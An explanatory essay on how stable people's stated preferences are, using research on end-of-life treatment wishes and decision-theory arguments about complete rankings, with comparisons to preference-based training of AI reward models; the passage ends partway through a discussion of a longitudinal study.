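# Are stated preferences stable enough to be learned as values? Evidence from changing treatment wishes

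## What a stable preference is and why learning values depends on it

A stated preference is what a person says they would choose or want in an interview, survey, form or rating. Hospitals, courts, economists and AI developers collect stated preferences and often act on them months or years later. That makes sense if the answer expressed a definite preference that the person still holds when others act on it. Medical treatment near the end of life is a good way to test this, because people write down their wishes in advance and some live to answer the same question again.

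In Next Avenue's *When Doctors Should Ignore End-of-Life Directives*, a physician tells the story of Sheila, an 88-year-old former hospice volunteer who had refused ventilators, feeding tubes and resuscitation in a written directive. When she arrived at an emergency room with sudden trouble breathing, the doctors could not yet tell whether she was dying. Her daughter, whom she had named as her surrogate, told them to do what was needed, and they put Sheila on a ventilator. Two days later she was out of intensive care. Six months later she had finished the book she was writing when she fell ill, and she said of life support, "I'd do it again if it would get me back to this."

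It is unclear whether Sheila changed her mind, because she spoke after the event, knowing that it had gone well, and her answer was conditional. *Ethical challenges in treatment-goal transitions in invasively ventilated ALS* (Bublitz, Becker and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer reversal. A 64-year-old woman with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, at first refused invasive ventilation. When her breathing failed, she consented to it, and she lived for another 40 months.

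### Preferences, values, goals and moods

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "someone prefers X to Y." "I would sooner die than spend a month on a ventilator" expresses a preference in this sense, but "I hate ventilators" does not, because it compares ventilators with nothing else. A value is a broader consideration, such as independence or time with one's family, that a person draws on in ranking many different options. A goal is a state of affairs the person is trying to bring about, like finishing a book. A mood is a passing state, such as low spirits, that can influence many answers at once without being about any of the options.

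The difference between a preference and a value matters because a preference can reverse while the values behind it stay the same. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a simple model of this in 1977. In his model, the utility of an option is the average of the person's ratings of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the person thinks each one is. News changes the probabilities but not the ratings.

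Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient rates a return to her old life at 1, death without machines at 0 and a long decline on a machine at −1. If she thinks ventilation has a one-in-ten chance of returning her to her old life and otherwise leads to a long decline, its value to her is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, so she refuses. If a doctor then convinces her that the chance is six in ten, the value rises to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so she accepts. Anyone who had written down only "no ventilator" would now be wrong about what she wants, though what she cares about hasn't changed. Sheila's "if it would get me back to this" fits this reading rather well.

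It is disputed how much preference change is of this kind. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes could explain much of what looks like change, including addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to doubt this, including the experience of growing up. A child who drops a favourite game for a new one has done more than learn new facts about the games.

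A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses or does. On the simplest rule, if someone picks X when Y was also available, X counts as at least as good as Y for that person. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choice alone, without reference to mental states. This is little help with ventilation near the end of life, because most people face that choice once, if at all, and by then many cannot speak. Anyone who wants to know their preference in advance has to ask. Philosophers disagree about how to interpret the answer. Some treat it as behaviour, like buying or voting. Others treat it as a report by someone with privileged access to their own mind, and only on this second view is there a preference that the answer could report correctly or incorrectly.

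Theorists usually also assume that preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. For example, someone who prefers home to a ward, and a ward to intensive care, also prefers home to intensive care. Being indifferent differs from having no ranking. A person who is indifferent between two hospitals will happily go to either, but a person asked whether the death of one friend would be worse than the death of two acquaintances may have no ranking. Philosophers dispute whether a rational person can lack a ranking of two options.

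### Asking now and acting later

An advance directive is a document in which a person states which treatment they want if they can no longer decide. The rules differ between countries. *Advance Decisions*, by the lawyer Ruck Keene (2026), describes the strict form used in England and Wales, called an "advance decision". An adult with mental capacity specifies a treatment they refuse and, if they like, the circumstances in which they refuse it. If they later lack the capacity to consent to that treatment, doctors must not give it. They cannot use an advance decision to demand a treatment. They can withdraw it at any time while they still have capacity, and need not do so in writing.

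The law has stricter rules for refusing life-sustaining treatment, such as resuscitation, mechanical ventilation, dialysis or tube feeding, without which a seriously ill person would probably die. The person must put the refusal in writing, sign it before a witness who also signs, and state that it applies even if their life is at risk. The refusal can then remain in force indefinitely, because the statute sets no renewal date.

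In this procedure, someone asks a person what they want, someone stores the answer, and someone else acts on it when the person can no longer answer. The last step can come years later. The woman with ALS made a directive after her tracheostomy, asking for ventilation to stop once she could no longer communicate with her eyes. Two years later, her eye signals had become so faint and inconsistent that her carers disagreed about whether they meant anything. Some nurses took the flickering as a sign that she wanted to live. By then, nobody could settle the matter by asking her again.

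Developers of AI systems follow the same three steps when they train on human feedback. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) classes this training as alignment by observing human preferences before deployment. In outline, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that can score any answer. They then train the AI system to produce answers that score highly. The reward model stores the raters' choices, which continue to shape the system without anyone asking the raters again.

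The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and only their difference affects the probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a rater picks A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. With equal scores it is 0.5, and with a gap of 3 it is about 0.95. Training starts from the raters' choices and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible. If raters pick A in 73 comparisons out of 100, and no other data affect the two scores, the fitted gap is about 1.

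In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) use the same model to study how people choose which of two patients should get a kidney. They write the formula above in terms of log-odds. Each patient's score is a weighted sum of features, such as the years of life the transplant would add and the number of dependents. The first patient's score minus the second's equals log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that the first patient gets the kidney.

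The formula makes two assumptions. First, it gives each option a single number. Numbers can always be ranked without cycles, so the fitted scores are complete and transitive whether or not the raters' preferences are. Second, it doesn't account for when a choice was made, so a rater's choice in January and the opposite choice in June count as two votes on the same question.

A directive governs the care of the person who made it, while a reward model usually pools many people's choices and shapes a system that others will use. Pooling can average out one rater's wavering. But a patient with capacity can revoke a directive just by saying so, whereas a rater who changes their mind about a comparison generally can't withdraw it. Rodemann and colleagues add that biases entering at this stage become part of the trained model and are hard to separate out afterwards.

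### Three questions about a stored answer

Acting on an old answer raises three questions, and evidence on one of them may be worth little on the others.

- Is there a definite preference to find?
- Does it last?
- If it changes, which version should other people follow?

A person may have no preference about tube feeding until somebody asks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences: those that reflection would close in exactly one way, those it could close in several ways, and those it cannot close at all. Careful questioning can uncover the preference in the first case but may partly create it in the second. A preference that a person forms while answering is called a constructed preference, and it depends on how the interviewer asks the question. The psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson argued in 1993 that people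 form many of their overall preferences this way.

Answers that people construct when asked can still be very repeatable. If an interviewer uses the same words every year, that framing may produce the same reply each time, and the replies will look like firm conviction. To find out whether the person had a definite preference before being asked, a researcher has to vary the wording as well as the date.

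Testing whether a preference lasts requires repeated interviews, spaced to suit how the preference will be used. Boerstler and colleagues put the same kidney cases to the same people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. This is a good way to detect day-to-day changes, and most surveys in AI research cannot do it because each participant answers only once. But it cannot show whether a preference will hold for ten years, and an advance directive may have to cover a period that long.

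Interviews cannot settle which version of a patient's wishes to follow. Under English law, an advance decision is invalid if the person has done anything "clearly inconsistent" with it remaining their "fixed decision". Ruck Keene notes that on a narrow reading only conduct before the loss of capacity counts, so doctors might have to withhold treatment from a patient who is begging for it. In a 2021 case, Mr Justice Poole read the words more broadly and counted later conduct too. Two people could agree on everything the patient had said and done, and when, and still disagree about which reading is right.

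### Error, fluctuation and lasting change

A person might give two different answers to the same question for at least three reasons. Measurement error occurs when an answer doesn't match what the person wanted at the time, perhaps because they misread the question or somebody else filled in the form. Fluctuation is movement back and forth with no lasting direction, as when a patient's answer changes with their mood. Lasting change is a shift that persists when an interviewer asks again.

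They produce different patterns of answers. Each invented sequence below shows ten monthly answers to the question "Would you accept a ventilator?", with R for refuse and A for accept.

| Explanation | Ten monthly answers | Most frequent answer | Neighbouring answers that agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One error | R R R R A R R R R R | R, 90% | 7 of 9 |
| Fluctuation | R A R R A A R A R R | R, 60% | 3 of 9 |
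| Lasting change | R R R R R R A A A A | R, 60% | 8 of 9 |

The third column gives what Boerstler and colleagues call response stability, the share of occasions on which a person gives their most frequent answer. The measure is useful but does not reflect the order of the answers, so the person who wavers and the person who has changed their mind both score 60%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to either row would give the same gap, about 0.41 in favour of refusing. That is the wrong way round for the person in the last row, who has wanted the ventilator for four months running.

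The problem is worse with only two interviews, because "refuse" followed by "accept" fits all three explanations. A third interview helps, but a slow fluctuation, such as a depression that lifts after half a year, can look like lasting change until the person returns to their earlier answer.

Slips are easier to isolate, because an interviewer can check for them at once. In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues showed a confirmation window after every choice. For each repeated case, participants went back to change their answer in under 2% of trials. Slips that people notice immediately are therefore rare, at least in that task, and cannot account for much of the wavering. The window would not have caught participants who misread a case and never realised it.

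Some of the remaining back-and-forth may be indifference rather than instability. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who is indifferent between two patients can pick one today and the other tomorrow while following the same rule. That person's answers would look like the middle row of the table.

An error in a stored record can also go unnoticed because nobody asks the person again. Kitzinger (2025), who observed three hearings in a Welsh case, describes a 90-year-old woman with dementia who had signed a refusal of any treatment that meant going into hospital. A nurse working for a charity had drafted it. According to the woman's daughter, her mother would not let the nurse read it back and signed to get her out of the house. When the daughter asked what should happen after a stroke, her mother told her to do what she liked. But the daughter also said that her mother feared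 cancer and had wanted the document to avoid what relatives had gone through. In November 2025 the judge found that the refusal had not reflected the woman's wishes even when she signed it, and ordered a note in her medical records saying that nobody should rely on it.

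## Whether preferences must form a complete ranking

The Welsh form recorded a wish that the woman did not have. A patient may also have no ranking of treatments to record. Anyone who scores treatments, or an AI system's answers, with single numbers assumes that a ranking always exists or that its absence does not matter. Decision theorists have argued since the 1950s about whether a rational person can lack one.

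A utility function gives each option a number. It represents a person's preferences if, for any options X and Y,

u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when the person likes X at least as much as Y.

Suppose a patient prefers home to a ward, a ward to intensive care, and intensive care to home. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would need u(home) > u(ward) > u(intensive care) > u(home), and no number is larger than itself. Incomplete preferences also rule out a utility function. If a patient can't rank a ventilator against comfort care, the function must still assign the two options equal or unequal numbers. Equal numbers would mean the patient is indifferent, and unequal numbers would mean the patient prefers one option, but neither is true of this patient.

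With a finite list of options, completeness and transitivity are also enough to give each option a score that matches the ranking. An option's score can be the number of options on the list that the person likes no better than it. Only the order of these scores is meaningful. Multiplying ratings by probabilities, as Jeffrey's model does, requires further conditions. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) lists the four conditions in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, which guarantees a utility function for gambles. They are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence requires a person who prefers X to Y to prefer a gamble on X to the same gamble with Y in its place. Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking.

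The theorem does not explain why anyone should meet these conditions. The usual argument is that people who don't can lose money and get nothing in return.

### Paying to go round in a circle

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 with an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean could also offer an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth $500. But the candidate also prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up. The dean makes three offers:

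1. Pay $20 to swap A for C.
2. Pay $20 to swap C for B.
3. Pay $20 to swap B for A.

The candidate accepts each one and ends up with the original contract, $60 poorer.

A candidate who foresees all three offers can refuse the second, because accepting it would lead them to accept the third and end up with A and less money. They prefer C to that outcome, so they keep C, having paid once for something they wanted.

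Gustafsson accepts this objection and rearranges the offers. The dean announces the whole plan in advance. The candidate can pay $20 at once and leave with A. If they decline, the dean will offer B in exchange for A, and if they decline that, C in exchange for A. The candidate would take C at the last offer, so the second offer is a choice between B and C, and they would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between B and A minus $20. If $20 is a small enough payment, they prefer A minus $20, so they pay for a contract they could have kept for free by declining all three offers.

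Few people will ever meet such a dean, but Gustafsson argues that preferences that could trap someone this way are defective even if nobody exploits them. The argument does not show how often real choices form cycles, which is a question for laboratory experiments. It also assumes that the candidate's preferences do not change. A patient who refuses a ventilator in January and accepts one in June has changed their mind, which does not violate transitivity.

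### Losing a dollar across a gap

Thornley's example of a gap is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who owns the egg and a dollar prefers having both to having the egg alone, but can't rank the album against either option. Another person offers the album for the egg and the dollar, and the owner, who doesn't think the album is worse, agrees. The same person then offers the egg for the album, and the owner again has no objection. The owner now has the egg without the dollar, which they like less than what they started with.

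Unlike the professor, the egg's owner could have refused either trade without going against any preference. Gustafsson therefore looks for a sequence that forces the loss. He adds a rule of caution: don't take a path that might leave you worse off than the alternative and can't leave you better off. Suppose the owner starts with just the egg and knows that four offers are coming. In dollars, they could be:

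1. Pay $1 and leave with the egg.
2. Pay $2 and leave with the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album and leave.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

The owner could keep the egg for free by refusing all four offers. But at the fourth offer the owner might accept or refuse, so refusing the third risks ending up with the album minus $1 when the album was available for free. Since the egg is no better than the album, a cautious owner would take the album at the third offer. At the second offer, the owner can't rank the egg minus $2 against the album, so might again accept or refuse. Refusing the first offer therefore risks ending up with the egg minus $2, and the other possible outcome, the album, is no better than the egg minus $1, so the cautious owner accepts the first offer and pays $1.

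Thornley replies that people with gaps in their preferences can follow a simple rule of never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. An owner who gave up A+ for the album would then refuse to swap the album for A. In the four-offer version, an owner who has turned down the album for free won't pay $1 for it at the last step, so they can safely refuse every offer and keep the egg.

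Thornley proves that the rule never forces people to choose an option they like less than another available one, provided that their preferences are transitive and they know in advance what they will be offered. Suppose someone passes up A and reaches a choice between B and C. They would have done this only if at least one of these was no worse than A. If the rule forced them to take C when they preferred B, it would have to forbid B for being worse than A. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A, so they would never have passed up A. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that a similar rule also works when the outcomes of choices are uncertain.

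A drawback of this rule is that a person's history now affects what they may choose. Suppose two people with the same preferences both own the album, but one inherited it and the other gave up the egg and a dollar for it. If someone offers them the egg, the rule allows the first to accept but not the second. Gustafsson objects that the dollar is gone either way, and that only the options still open should matter. The drawback seems tolerable for people deciding for themselves, since the rule only settles choices that their preferences leave open. It is a bigger problem for stored preferences. A treatment form usually records what a patient chose and omits much of what they turned down, so a doctor reading it years later would not know which options the rule excludes.

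The philosopher John Broome also thinks that past choices matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, he holds that someone who chose law over music should not later move to a worse career in music while still endorsing the first choice. But if they repudiate that choice, they can move without being irrational, even if they end up worse off than they might have been.

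### A week that doesn't tip the balance

These arguments assume that a gap in a person's ranking is different from indifference. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that in 1954 Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, found the two hard to tell apart. A person in either state may pick at random. The small-improvement argument offers a test for distinguishing them.

Take a patient who is torn between living longer on a ventilator and having comfort care, which relieves symptoms without trying to prolong life. Now add a week to the time on the ventilator. The patient would be glad of the week, but is still torn. In steps:

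1. The patient prefers neither ventilation nor comfort care.
2. The patient prefers ventilation with the extra week to ventilation without it.
3. The patient does not prefer ventilation with the extra week to comfort care.

If the patient had been indifferent at the start, the week would have decided the choice, just as an extra dollar decides a choice between two equal piles of cash. It didn't, so the patient was not indifferent. The philosopher Joseph Raz made the same argument in 1986 about a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, for whom a slightly better legal career would not decide the choice.

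The second step fails for a patient who would regard another week on the machine as a burden, so an interviewer has to check it. The argument also assumes that if someone is indifferent between two options, anything better than one is better than the other. Gustafsson's coffee drinker shows how this assumption could fail. The drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three and prefers three. If the drinker were indifferent between amounts they can't tell apart, their preferences would be intransitive without forming a cycle. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic money pump does not cover such cases, and that extending it to them requires gambles and a further principle about choosing between gambles.

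A patient might treat treatments as equal in the same coarse way, so an improvement of a week could be too small to register. A larger improvement would test this. If a month, which the patient would plainly notice and welcome, still leaves them torn, coarse perception is a poor explanation.

### One ranking, several, or none

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, even as a standard for rational people. His example was a drinker who prefers a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea. The drinker's preference reverses when the odds are reversed, but the drinker won't name the exact odds at which it changes. Aumann saw no reason why a rational person should have to name them. He showed that much of utility theory still holds without completeness. A single function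 can still give X a higher number than Y whenever the person prefers X to Y, but a higher number no longer proves that the person prefers X. Two years later Aumann corrected two of the theorems, which needed stronger assumptions.

A set of utility functions can record the gaps as well. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that such a set exists for preferences over gambles that meet the standard conditions other than completeness. The person prefers one option to another when every function in the set scores it at least as high and at least one scores it higher. When the functions disagree, there is a gap. Here are two invented functions for the torn patient:

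| Option | Function that favours time | Function that favours comfort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ventilation | 6 | 3 |
| Ventilation plus a week | 8 | 4 |
| Comfort care | 4 | 8 |

Both functions favour the extra week, but they disagree about whether ventilation is better than comfort care, with or without that week. If each further week adds the same amounts, the patient is still torn at four extra weeks. At five, ventilation equals comfort care on the second function and scores far higher on the first, so the patient prefers it. An interviewer could therefore try to measure the width of a gap by finding how many extra weeks it takes for the patient to prefer ventilation.

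Gaps cause more trouble when chance is involved, as it nearly always is in intensive care. Suppose a coin toss has decided the contents of two boxes. The first holds the egg and a dollar if the coin landed heads, and the album and a dollar if it landed tails. The second holds the album for heads and the egg for tails. The egg's owner can't rank the boxes' contents whichever way the coin landed. But both boxes offer an even chance of egg or album, and the first adds a dollar, so every function in the owner's set ranks the first box higher. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody considers a principle that rules out preferring the first box, which is that a person shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse. He argues that any plausible theory for people with gaps that obeys this principle must violate transitivity. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023)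 proves a related result. If preferences have enough gaps, independence is incompatible with the principle that someone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. A defender of gaps therefore has to give up at least one principle that seems sensible.

Raz thought that some gaps in a person's ranking are part of what it means to value a thing. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. On his account, this is because refusing to put companionship and money on one scale is part of being a companion, not because companionship is worth more than the sum on offer. He also held that a person with two incommensurable options has reason to choose either.

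Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts that neither of the torn person's options is better and that they aren't equal, but argues that they can still be compared. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect can't make comparable things incomparable. Applying this to each step back up the line, she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too.

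Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this argument resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing them all does. "Comparable" is a vague word, and a series of small steps can lead us to apply a vague word where it no longer fits. This is a serious objection to the line of sculptors, but it does not affect the small-improvement argument.

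Other philosophers deny that there are any gaps. On one view, the torn patient does prefer one of the two treatments but doesn't know which. Working out what one cares about most is hard, and a person who is unsure which of two options they prefer will often still be unsure after one of them is slightly improved. Gustafsson's account of preference makes it easier to believe that there are no gaps. He treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options a certain way if one compared them. A calculator has no stored answer to most sums but can work them out. Similarly, the preferences of a patient who has never thought about tube feeding can still be complete, as long as thinking about it would produce a ranking.

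Broome and others attribute the hesitation to vagueness in language. "Better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, so it may be indeterminate which of two treatments is better even though one of the usual three relations (better, worse or equally good) holds. The small-improvement argument alone can rule out neither ignorance nor vagueness as the explanation.

### What each view predicts

A single answer can't show whether someone's preferences form a complete ranking. As Petersen writes in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, someone who picks A over B may prefer A, be indifferent or be unable to compare them, and might pick B next time. Repeating the question can show that the person wavers, but not why. To find out why, an interviewer would also need to improve each option slightly and give the person time to reflect.

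| Why the person wavers | Small improvement to one option | Reflection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indifference | They choose the improved option | They remain happy with either |
| Incomparability or parity | They still waver | They remain torn, unless they commit to one |
| Ignorance of their own ranking | They mostly still waver | They settle on one answer |

The interviewer should improve each option in turn. A patient who slightly prefers comfort care but sometimes answers carelessly would also resist an extra week on the ventilator, and so might seem to have a gap in their ranking. Making comfort care a little better would distinguish the two cases, because it would strengthen a slight preference, while a patient with a real gap would keep wavering.

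Reflection is harder to interpret. If a patient thinks for a month and then answers the same way every time, they may have discovered a ranking or made one. Chang's theory allows for the second, because she argues that a person can commit to one of two options that are on a par and so create a reason to stick to it. One way to check is to give similar patients different but equally fair aids to reflection. If the patients had rankings to discover, the choice of aid should make no difference to what they decide on average. If one aid steers most people to ventilation and the other to comfort care, the aids have helped to form the preferences. It is also inconclusive if a patient hasn't settled after a month, because they may have needed longer.

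Steady answers don't prove that a patient has a complete ranking either. A patient who is torn between options will still look consistent if they always tick the first box, or if they follow Thornley's rule after an early choice.

The difference matters when fitting scores to choices. Suppose a torn patient chooses ventilation over comfort care half the time, and still half the time when ventilation comes with an extra week, but always chooses ventilation with the extra week over ventilation without it. In a Bradley–Terry model, the first two results imply that all three options have the same score, while the third implies that ventilation with the extra week scores far higher than ventilation without it. No set of scores fits all three results, and collecting more answers from the same patient would not help.

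## Repeated interviews about life-sustaining treatment

Asking patients the same question again is the most direct way to find out whether their answers last, though it cannot give a ranking to a patient who is torn between options. Researchers have been doing this for more than thirty years, and two reviews of their work seem to disagree. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) covers 59 articles on whether people's wishes about end-of-life care change over time. In 17 of the 24 articles with enough data to calculate stability, more than 70% of preferences were stable. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) covers 25 later studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of those studies, at least half of the patients changed their wishes.

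### Different ways of counting change

The two figures disagree partly because the reviewers used different cutoffs. A study in which 60% of patients kept to their wishes would count against stability in the 2014 figure, because it falls short of 70%. It would not be among the ten unstable studies in the 2025 figure, because only 40% of its patients changed. If the same cutoff is applied to both reviews, at most 7 of the 24 earlier studies can have found that half or more of the preferences changed, compared with 10 of the 25 later ones. The remaining difference is a good deal smaller than the headline figures suggest.

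The counting rules also raise the later figures. Murali and colleagues class a patient as unstable if the patient changes their answer at least once during a study, even if they change it back. When a study gave several figures for the share of patients who changed, Murali and colleagues used the highest.

Auriemma and colleagues combined studies that counted people with studies that counted preferences, and the two counts can give different estimates of stability. Suppose an interviewer asks about five treatments, and each answer has an independent one-in-ten chance of being different next time. Then 90% of the preferences would be stable, but only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the people would give the same five answers as before.

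In the earlier review, Auriemma and colleagues found that preferences were generally more stable among inpatients and seriously ill outpatients than among older people without a serious illness. If that also holds for the later studies, including only seriously ill people should have made preferences look more stable in the 2025 review, so it would not explain the lower stability reported there.

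Murali and colleagues think earlier reviews found stability because they relied on studies with only two interviews, a short time apart. Thirteen of the 25 studies they reviewed also had only two interviews, and those studies tended to find less change. This explanation is the most promising, and one of the 25 studies gives enough detail to check the arithmetic.

### What another interview adds

Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues (2019), in *The stability of treatment preferences among patients with advanced cancer*, followed 104 patients at nine American cancer centres. Their oncologists expected them to live for six months or less. Interviewers asked whether they would prefer treatment that extended life as much as possible, even if it meant more pain, or care that relieved pain as much as possible, even if it meant a shorter life. They asked again every month, up to three times. After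 one month, 84 patients (81%) gave the same answer, and 71 (68%) never changed their answer during follow-up.

This doesn't mean the patients became less sure of themselves. If every patient had the same constant chance of switching between one monthly interview and the next, regardless of whether they had switched before, the estimated chance of not switching, based on the first month, would be 84/104, or 0.808. Thirty patients stayed in the study for one month, 30 for two and 44 for three.

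| Length of follow-up | Patients | Chance of never switching | Expected number who never switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month | 30 | 0.808 | 24.2 |
| Two months | 30 | 0.808² = 0.652 | 19.6 |
| Three months | 44 | 0.808³ = 0.527 | 23.2 |
| All | 104 | | 67.0 |

The calculation predicts that 67 patients never change, and Jabbarian and colleagues observed 71. The extra interviews are therefore enough to explain the fall from 81% to 68%.

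A gap of four patients is about what chance would produce in a group this size. We would also expect a gap in this direction if, contrary to the assumption of equal chances, some patients change their minds much more often than others. Many of those patients would have switched by the first month. The patients who remained would be firmer than average, so more than 67 would reach the end unchanged.

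The calculation also makes the doubtful assumption that patients who left would have kept switching at the same rate as those who stayed. Sixty of the 104 patients had left by the third month. Jabbarian and colleagues suspect that those with the fastest-growing cancers dropped out and that the remaining patients made preferences look more stable than they were. The calculation takes its rate from the first month, so only the second and third months test the model.

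The next table applies the same rate to further interviews to show how much the number of interviews could matter. For comparison, the last column assumes that nobody changes their mind but one answer in twenty is a mistake.

| Interviews | Patients who change at least once, if 19% switch each time | Patients who seem to change, if 5% of answers are slips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 19% | 10% |
| 3 | 35% | 14% |
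| 4 | 47% | 19% |
| 7 | 72% | 30% |

Nearly three quarters of these patients changed their wishes at least once over seven interviews, but a study with only two interviews would have found a change in one fifth of them.

### Fluctuation, drift and slips

Murali and colleagues looked for this effect across the 15 studies they rated as good. They fitted a straight line relating the number of interviews in a study to the share of its patients who changed their wishes. Each extra interview was associated with a rise of 7 percentage points in that share (95% confidence interval 2 to 12). In a separate fit, the share stayed about the same regardless of the length of follow-up.

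If most changes were lasting, the opposite pattern would be more likely. Two interviews can detect that a patient has gone from refusing a ventilator to accepting one permanently, as long as one comes before the change and one after. Extra interviews in between would add nothing, but a longer wait would find more people who had changed their minds. When answers go back and forth, a second interview after a year may find no more changes than one after a month, but each additional interview is another chance to record a different answer. The results therefore fit fluctuation better than lasting change.

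They fit slips just as well. Between two interviews and seven, the share of patients who change rises by about 11 points per interview in the table's switching column and by about 4 in its slips column, and both figures fall within the interval from 2 to 12. A 5 per cent rate of slips may be high for a simple question, since participants in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study rarely went back to correct a choice. It seems more plausible for a very ill person answering a long hypothetical question over the telephone.

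The regression is weak evidence. It has only fifteen data points, one per study, and they are not all independent, because two of the papers come from a single heart-failure trial in Singapore and two from a single American trial. Murali and colleagues call the results exploratory. They tested each factor separately, so the association with the number of interviews may be due to something else, such as the illness or the wording of the question.

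The flat line for follow-up is especially fragile. One of the 15 studies had only two interviews spread over six years, and fewer than a quarter of its patients changed their goals. A study so much longer than most can flatten a line almost by itself. Even taken at face value, the interval leaves room for a rise of about 8 percentage points per year of follow-up or a fall of about 7. (The same six-year study is the evidence that *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, a review, gives for calling treatment preferences dynamic. The review describes its results as "considerable shifts".)

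A better test would use the order of each patient's answers, which is lost when we only count the patients who ever changed. If people only fluctuate, interviews a year apart should agree about as often as interviews four months apart, but if they drift, agreement should fall as the gap grows. Jabbarian and colleagues describe some patients' individual answers, including those of three patients whom the count treats as equally unstable. Two chose longer life at three interviews in a row and then comfort at the last. The third chose comfort, then longer life, then comfort, then longer life.

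### Heart failure in Singapore and organ failure in the Netherlands

*Instability in End-of-Life Care Preference Among Heart Failure Patients* (Malhotra, Hu and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the highest rates of change. The researchers recruited 282 patients in Singapore with moderate to severe symptoms and interviewed them every four months for up to two years. Among the 200 who gave at least two interviews, 64% changed the type of care they preferred at least once. Some moved towards aggressive treatment and others away from it. *Instability in Preference for Place of Death* (Malhotra, Bundoc and colleagues, 2021) reports that 66% of patients in the same trial changed their preferred place of death at least once.

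Visits every four months for two years allow seven interviews. If every patient had completed all seven, a 16% chance of switching between one interview and the next would be enough to produce the 64% who changed in Singapore. If every patient had completed four, the chance would have to be 29%. The 19% from the American cancer patients lies between these, so the difference between the two cohorts may be much smaller than the gap between 64% and 19%. The share who changed in Singapore also grew with time, but because the interviews came at fixed intervals, the growth could be due to the passage of time or to repeated asking.

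Some patients seem to change their preferences because they learn something. Malhotra and colleagues found that patients who understood their prognosis had about half the odds of preferring aggressive care. Patients who had discussed their wishes with the person who would decide for them had 1.8 times the odds of moving from aggressive to less aggressive care. In the American cohort, 14 of the 48 patients who did not describe themselves as terminally ill switched within a month, compared with 6 of the 48 who did, a barely statistically significant difference. As in Jeffrey's model, patients who learn something can change their answers without changing their values, and counting changed answers doesn't distinguish these patients from those who waver.

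A Dutch team that included Houben and Janssen interviewed patients with advanced chronic organ failure over a year about whether they would accept life-sustaining treatments. This study, too, had more than two rounds of interviews, and Murali and colleagues list it among the ten in which at least half of the patients changed their wishes. They left it out of their regression because they rated its quality as fair.

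### Steady groups and unsteady people

In *Changes in Preferences for Life-Sustaining Treatment Among Older Persons with Advanced Illness*, Fried, Van Ness and colleagues (2007) spent two years following 226 people aged 60 or over who lived at home and had advanced cancer, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Interviewers asked whether they would accept a burdensome treatment at a given risk of dying anyway, and a less burdensome one at a given risk of severe disability. The overall proportion who would accept treatment hardly changed from the first interview to the last, though willingness to undergo burdensome treatment or risk severe cognitive disability declined slightly.

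In a second analysis, the same team followed individual preferences over time in about 180 people with the same illnesses. Pallimed's *Changing treatment preferences over time; Neuropathy review* (2007), a post on a palliative-care blog, gives the wording of one question. The interviewer asked people whether they would want to spend up to a week in hospital, treated with antibiotics and oxygen, if they would die otherwise. With the treatment, they would survive but remain in bed and need help with all their daily activities.

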